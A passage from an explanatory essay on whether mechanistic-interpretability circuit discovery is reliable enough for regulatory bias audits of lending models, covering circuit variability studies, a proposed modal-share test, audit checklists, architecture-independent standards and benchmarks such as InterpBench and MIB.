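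### Different circuits, same job

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), published two months before Mahale's paper, provides evidence for a less worrying interpretation. If the software picks one of many interchangeable circuits, two auditors with different lists may have found the same mechanism.

Researchers studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and must continue with "D". They sorted words into four groups by how common the words were in the training data, and added a mixed group as a control. They ran three searches per group in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

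The circuits for rare and common words looked different. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits for the same group of words overlapped by 38.5% on average, and two circuits for different groups overlapped by 36.6%. The difference is small but statistically reliable, and a researcher could easily have concluded from it that the model handles rare words with a separate mechanism.

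However, connections that the search had selected for only one group improved accuracy on the other groups' words by 81% to 97% as much as on that group's own. In all but the smallest model, the connections selected for at least three of the five groups recovered about 99% of the full circuits' performance. Circuits from repeated searches also performed 99.0% to 101.7% as well on one another's data as on their own, although in the largest model as few as 21% of the connections appeared in all three searches.

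To check that their procedure could detect a difference when one existed, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two rules that relied on different components. The same procedure detected different mechanisms in these models.

Mahale answers this objection by comparing which prompts the circuits got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

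The number supports that conclusion less than it appears to. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, depending on the circuit's size. If the choice is between two names, 51% accuracy is close to chance, and there is no reason to expect two such circuits to agree. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of prompts if their errors were independent, and the highest agreement Mahale observed was 92%. So the good circuits make their few mistakes on different prompts, which reveals little about how they reach the right answers.

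The two studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the data but kept the search method fixed, and nearly all their circuits did the task well. Mahale mostly changed the method, and many of the circuits did the task badly. The results are consistent on the one point where the designs overlap, since choosing a new sample of prompts hardly affected Mahale's rate of disagreement.

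Other work also suggests that results are fairly stable when the method stays the same. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched three times, with different seeds and data, for the circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, and the results overlapped by 80% to 100%. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), circuits from two samples of examples shared 58% to 77% of their connections, but the steering vectors built from them were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.97. However, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that one popular gradient method produces noticeably different circuits when the sample changes, and it offers a more stable version. It also reports that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so auditors should analyse each template separately.

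This suggests that auditors should compare what their circuits do before comparing their lists of heads. Each auditor could run the other's circuit on applications the other has never seen. If the first auditor's circuit reproduces the gender gap equally well on the second auditor's applications, the two auditors share a finding even if half the heads differ. Each could also repeat the search several times and report only the heads that most searches find. Bayat Makou and colleagues gained about five percentage points of accuracy by combining searches in this way.

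Auditors would need to agree on which connections to keep when they run a circuit. A strict rule keeps only the connections that the search selected. A looser rule keeps every connection leaving any component that has at least one selected connection. For the connections common to all five groups, the looser rule raised accuracy in the largest model by 85 percentage points. Two auditors could therefore examine the same circuit and disagree about whether it explains nearly everything or very little.

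### A test for filing a claim

Mahale proposes that nobody should file a claim about a model's internals without showing how many defensible analyses support it. The filer lists the choices that a competent analyst could make, with a published source for each, and fixes the rule that turns a circuit into a claim. After running the analyses, the filer calculates two numbers:

modal share = analyses that support the commonest claim / all analyses

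disagreement rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / N(N − 1)

N is the number of analyses, n is the number that support a particular claim, and the sum runs over all the claims. The disagreement rate is the chance that two different analyses picked at random lead to different claims. A claim passes at a tolerance of 20% if its modal share is at least 80%.

Suppose an auditor runs ten analyses of the bank's model. Six indicate that gender reaches the last token mainly through the late layers, three point to the middle layers and one to the early layers. The modal share is 6/10 = 0.6. Counting each pair in both orders, 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 of the 10 × 9 = 90 pairs match, so the disagreement rate is 1 − 36/90 = 0.6. The claim about late layers fails because the modal share is below 0.8.

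The two numbers are equal here by coincidence. With a split of 8, 1 and 1, the modal share would be 0.8 and the claim would pass, but the disagreement rate would be 1 − 56/90 = 0.38. A claim can therefore pass with a tolerance of 20% when more than a third of pairs disagree. Still, nothing in Mahale's experiment passed. The vaguest version of the statement, with only two possible values, had a modal share of 72.9%.

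Ten analyses are also too few for a firm verdict. If exactly 80% of all defensible analyses support a claim and the auditor draws ten at random, seven or fewer will support it about a third of the time, and a claim that deserves to pass will fail. Fifty or a hundred would be better, which is practical with gradient methods on a small model.

A more serious problem is that the filer controls the inputs. A bank could leave out the settings that give awkward results, or make the claim so vague that everything supports it. A claim such as "Information about gender passes through several layers" would probably score a perfect 1. The supervisor or a standards body should therefore set the list of options and the form of the claim before anyone runs the analyses. An advantage of Mahale's test is that the supervisor only has to decide which metrics and methods are defensible, not which one is right.

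### When everyone agrees on the wrong answer

Analyses can agree and still be wrong, since they may all have the same flaw. Disagreement can be misleading too. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies, by Bilal Chughtai and colleagues in 2023 and Dashiell Stander and colleagues in 2024, of how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group (two shuffles of a pack of cards, for example, combine into a third). The studies reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism. A third, by Wilson Wu and colleagues, later found that both were partly right, but that differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare. A bank with a disputed audit can't wait for a later study to settle it, as researchers studying small networks on a clean mathematical problem could.

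To catch such problems earlier, Lan and colleagues outline a ten-step audit of a patching study:

1. Define the behaviour and the hypotheses.
2. Collect the model version, code, prompts, random seeds and metrics.
3. Check that the prompts are relevant and that no test data has leaked into the search.
4. Check that the altered prompts still look like normal input and really change the model's behaviour.
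5. Check that the metric suits the hypothesis.
6. Check that the researchers patched the components that the claim is about, at the right level of detail.
7. Run the clean and altered prompts without any patch, as baselines.
8. Reproduce some of the results.
9. Repeat the analysis with other metrics, alterations, seeds and kinds of prompt.
10. Review the causal interpretation, look for components that are redundant or work against the behaviour, and record the limitations.

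Mahale's experiment amounts to the ninth step carried out on a very large scale. The list has no separate step for matched random controls, although Lan and colleagues elsewhere recommend comparisons with random baselines. An audit of attention heads should add that step.

An invented medical case illustrates the process. A model reads short descriptions of patients and flags possible heart attacks as urgent. Researchers use patching to identify the components responsible, with impressive results. The auditors check the data and the altered descriptions and find nothing wrong. They rerun the main experiments with new seeds and similar prompts, and get effects of about the same size. They then notice that the researchers measured success by the probability of "urgent" alone. When the auditors switch to the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", several of the components identified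 as important have almost no effect, or a negative one. The central claim fails, and the researchers have to repeat the study before any hospital can rely on it.

Suppose, for example, that the model gives "urgent" a probability of 10%, "non-urgent" 20% and all other words 70%. A patch then raises the logits of both answers by 1. The probability of "urgent" rises to 18%, which looks like a large effect, but "non-urgent" rises to 36% and is still twice as likely. The patch has made the model more likely to give one of the two answers without making "urgent" any more likely relative to "non-urgent".

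The example is useful because the mistaken finding was reproduced successfully, and reproduction is the check most people would think of first. A second auditor who copied the first one's method would have confirmed the mistake.

#### Guidelines that can change

Lan and colleagues would prefer guidelines that work like Wikipedia articles, which anyone can challenge with evidence and editors can revise at any time. A fixed checklist can go out of date, and one written a few years ago might well have told auditors to report probabilities. Each proposed rule would have its own page linking to the experiments for and against it. The page could include failed replications and small negative results that never become papers and that researchers now mostly share in forum threads and private messages. Professional auditors would use the rules that survived this scrutiny.

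They also want a record of what each claim depends on. If an audit relies on an earlier finding about a metric and someone later refutes that finding, everyone who used it should get a warning.

One objection is that the field changes too quickly for any standard to last. Lan and colleagues reply that particular tools come and go but general techniques such as patching and steering will endure, much as good programming practice has outlived many tools. That seems right at least for patching, whose main lessons have held up for several years. They also say nobody should adopt or trust such a system until people have tested and refined it in practice, and it has no community of users yet.

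A constantly changing document is awkward for a bank, which needs to know on the day of the audit what it has to do. Dated versions would solve most of this problem. The audit report would cite the version the auditor followed, and a later revision would reopen the audit only if it affected a test the conclusion depended on.

### What carries over to another model

A head's number has no meaning outside its own model. Swapping the third and seventh heads in a layer of GPT-2, along with all their matrices, would leave every output unchanged, because the layer adds up its heads' contributions. Head 10.7 suppresses names in GPT-2 Small, but there is no reason to expect head 10.7 in another model to do anything similar.

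Two copies of the same model may differ if they were trained from different random starting points. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) examines whether heads keep their functions across such copies, and warns against treating a circuit from one copy as an explanation until it also appears in others. The paper matches heads by their attention patterns, which show which token reads from which, because these patterns mean the same thing in every copy, unlike the internal vectors. If a developer retrains the model that the bank uses, the auditor should repeat the search from scratch.

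In some models it isn't obvious what to count as a head. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each layer but only eight sets of keys and values, each shared by four heads. Patching one set of values changes four heads, while patching a head's output changes only one, so an auditor using the first method could report a single component where an auditor using the second reports four. The random controls also have to be the same kind of component, since a shared set of values would look unusually powerful compared with single heads.

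Other models use ordinary attention in only a few layers. Jamba, from AI21 Labs, uses it in one layer out of eight. The other layers use a component called Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at every token. Mamba has no conventional attention weights for an auditor to read. Its summary can carry the word "female" to the end of a loan application without using any attention head, so an audit that covered only the heads could miss it. The auditor can still patch the output of a Mamba layer and measure the logit difference, as with a head.

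A standard that named heads, or even required auditors to examine attention, would therefore stop working as soon as a bank changed its model. A standard that specified the tests would survive the change:

| The standard fixes | The auditor works out for each model |
|---|---|
| Paired applications, with the logit difference as the main measure | Which tokens stand for "Good" and "Bad", and which swaps keep the token count equal |
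| What value replaces a component, and from which reference set | Which components move information between tokens |
| A search on one set of applications and a test on another | Which components and paths carry the gender gap |
| At least 19 matched random controls | What counts as a match, given shared parts and different kinds of layer |
| A report of how much of the gap the components explain, and how much remains | How many components it takes |

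The checks that Alam recommends for head scores would fit into the same framework, because none of them depends on a particular architecture.

Deciding how much to standardize is harder. If Mahale's auditors agreed only on the metric, they would still disagree in 59.4% of pairs, so a standard has to settle several choices together. If it settled all of them, two auditors with the same software would always get the same result, including any error built into the settings. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, addresses a similar problem by reporting several checks instead of one score, because the choice of ablation can change the conclusion about a circuit and even reverse the ranking of methods.

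A sensible compromise would be to require one main analysis, identical for every bank, plus a few variations. Two metrics, two replacement values and two sets of prompts, for instance, would give eight analyses. The main analysis makes banks comparable, and the other seven show whether its conclusion depends on the settings. If only three of the eight locate the gap in the same group of components, auditors should report that the gap exists but that its location is uncertain.

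### Testing tools and auditors on known circuits

None of this shows whether the agreed method finds the right components. Testing that requires a model whose circuit is known in advance. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer, so researchers have to build models with known circuits.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built 86 transformers with known circuits for *InterpBench*. Most began as short programs, which a tool called Tracr translated directly into a transformer's weights. Such transformers do what the program specifies, but most of their weights are zero, so they look nothing like ordinary models. The researchers therefore trained a new transformer to imitate the internal computation of each one. During training they repeatedly patched both models in the same way and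 penalised the new one whenever its output differed from the original's. They also patched the parts of the new model that were supposed to play no role, and penalised any change in its output. The resulting model has fairly natural weights and a known circuit.

Researchers can then use AUROC to measure how well a search method ranks connections from the true circuit above the rest. On 16 of the models, a method called ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and checks the effect, did significantly better than simple attribution patching. A version of attribution patching that averages gradients over several points did about as well as ACDC. ACDC also clearly outperformed another method in the new test, though an earlier comparison that relied on circuits found by hand had not shown a clear difference between the two.

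The answers are open to some doubt, because under zero ablation some components outside the official circuits affected the output. Gupta and colleagues attribute this either to zero ablation's known unreliability or to circuits that are not entirely correct. The models are also tiny, and each performs a single task.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark with four ordinary language models and four tasks, including the name task, arithmetic and school science questions. It supplies the altered version of every prompt, because the alteration largely determines what a patch measures. For example, replacing a name with a random one tests something different from swapping the two names. A standard for lending audits would need to specify its altered applications for the same reason. *MIB* also keeps one set of test items private so that nobody can tune a method to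 them.

Nobody knows the true circuits in those four models, so MIB scores how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

Here m is a logit difference, and "nothing" means the model with every component ablated. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated model 0, then f is 0.75. The researchers calculate f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and combine the results, so a method can't score well just because someone chose a size that favors it. That would remove one of the main causes of disagreement in Mahale's experiment.

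They combine the results in two ways. The first gives higher scores to circuits that perform the task well. The second measures how far f is from 1 in either direction, so a circuit must also include the components that work against the behaviour to score well. Bias auditors should prefer the second, because some heads reduce a gender gap and a report that left them out would misdescribe the model.

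MIB adds one model with a known circuit, built in the style of InterpBench. On this model, the best method had an AUROC of 0.81 and random scores had 0.44. Patching every connection individually, which the faster methods try to approximate, got only 0.28. On GPT-2 Small, where the score measures behaviour, the same procedure did best. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is so slow, and that testing connections one at a time can miss what happens when several change together. Either way, a method that reproduces behaviour well on one model may fail to recover the mechanism in another.

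A method that scores 0.81 still makes many errors. Suppose a model has 1,000 connections and 20 belong to the circuit. A method with roughly that score might catch 15 of the 20 but also flag about 245 of the other 980, so about 94% of the connections it flagged would not belong to the circuit. Methods are improving, though. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on MIB, reports that combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components whose contribution was unstable.

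Supervisors could use models like these to test auditors as well as tools, much as medical laboratories must be tested on samples whose contents the organiser already knows. An auditor might receive 20 small rating models, ten with a hidden route from gender to the rating and ten without. If every model had a route, an auditor who always reported one would get full marks. With the mixed set, someone who guessed would classify 15 or more correctly only about 2% of the time. The organiser could score separately whether the auditor named the right components. The test could also include models with shared keys and values or with few attention layers, to check that the auditor can adapt.

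Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case check, since a method that fails on such simple models will not be faithful on large ones. Passing is much weaker evidence about large models, because a model with one tidy circuit is easier to analyse than a language model that does thousands of things. Larger test models should be possible, since Liu and Chen have already planted hidden routes in models of up to seven billion parameters, about the size of the open-weight models in many of the bias studies.
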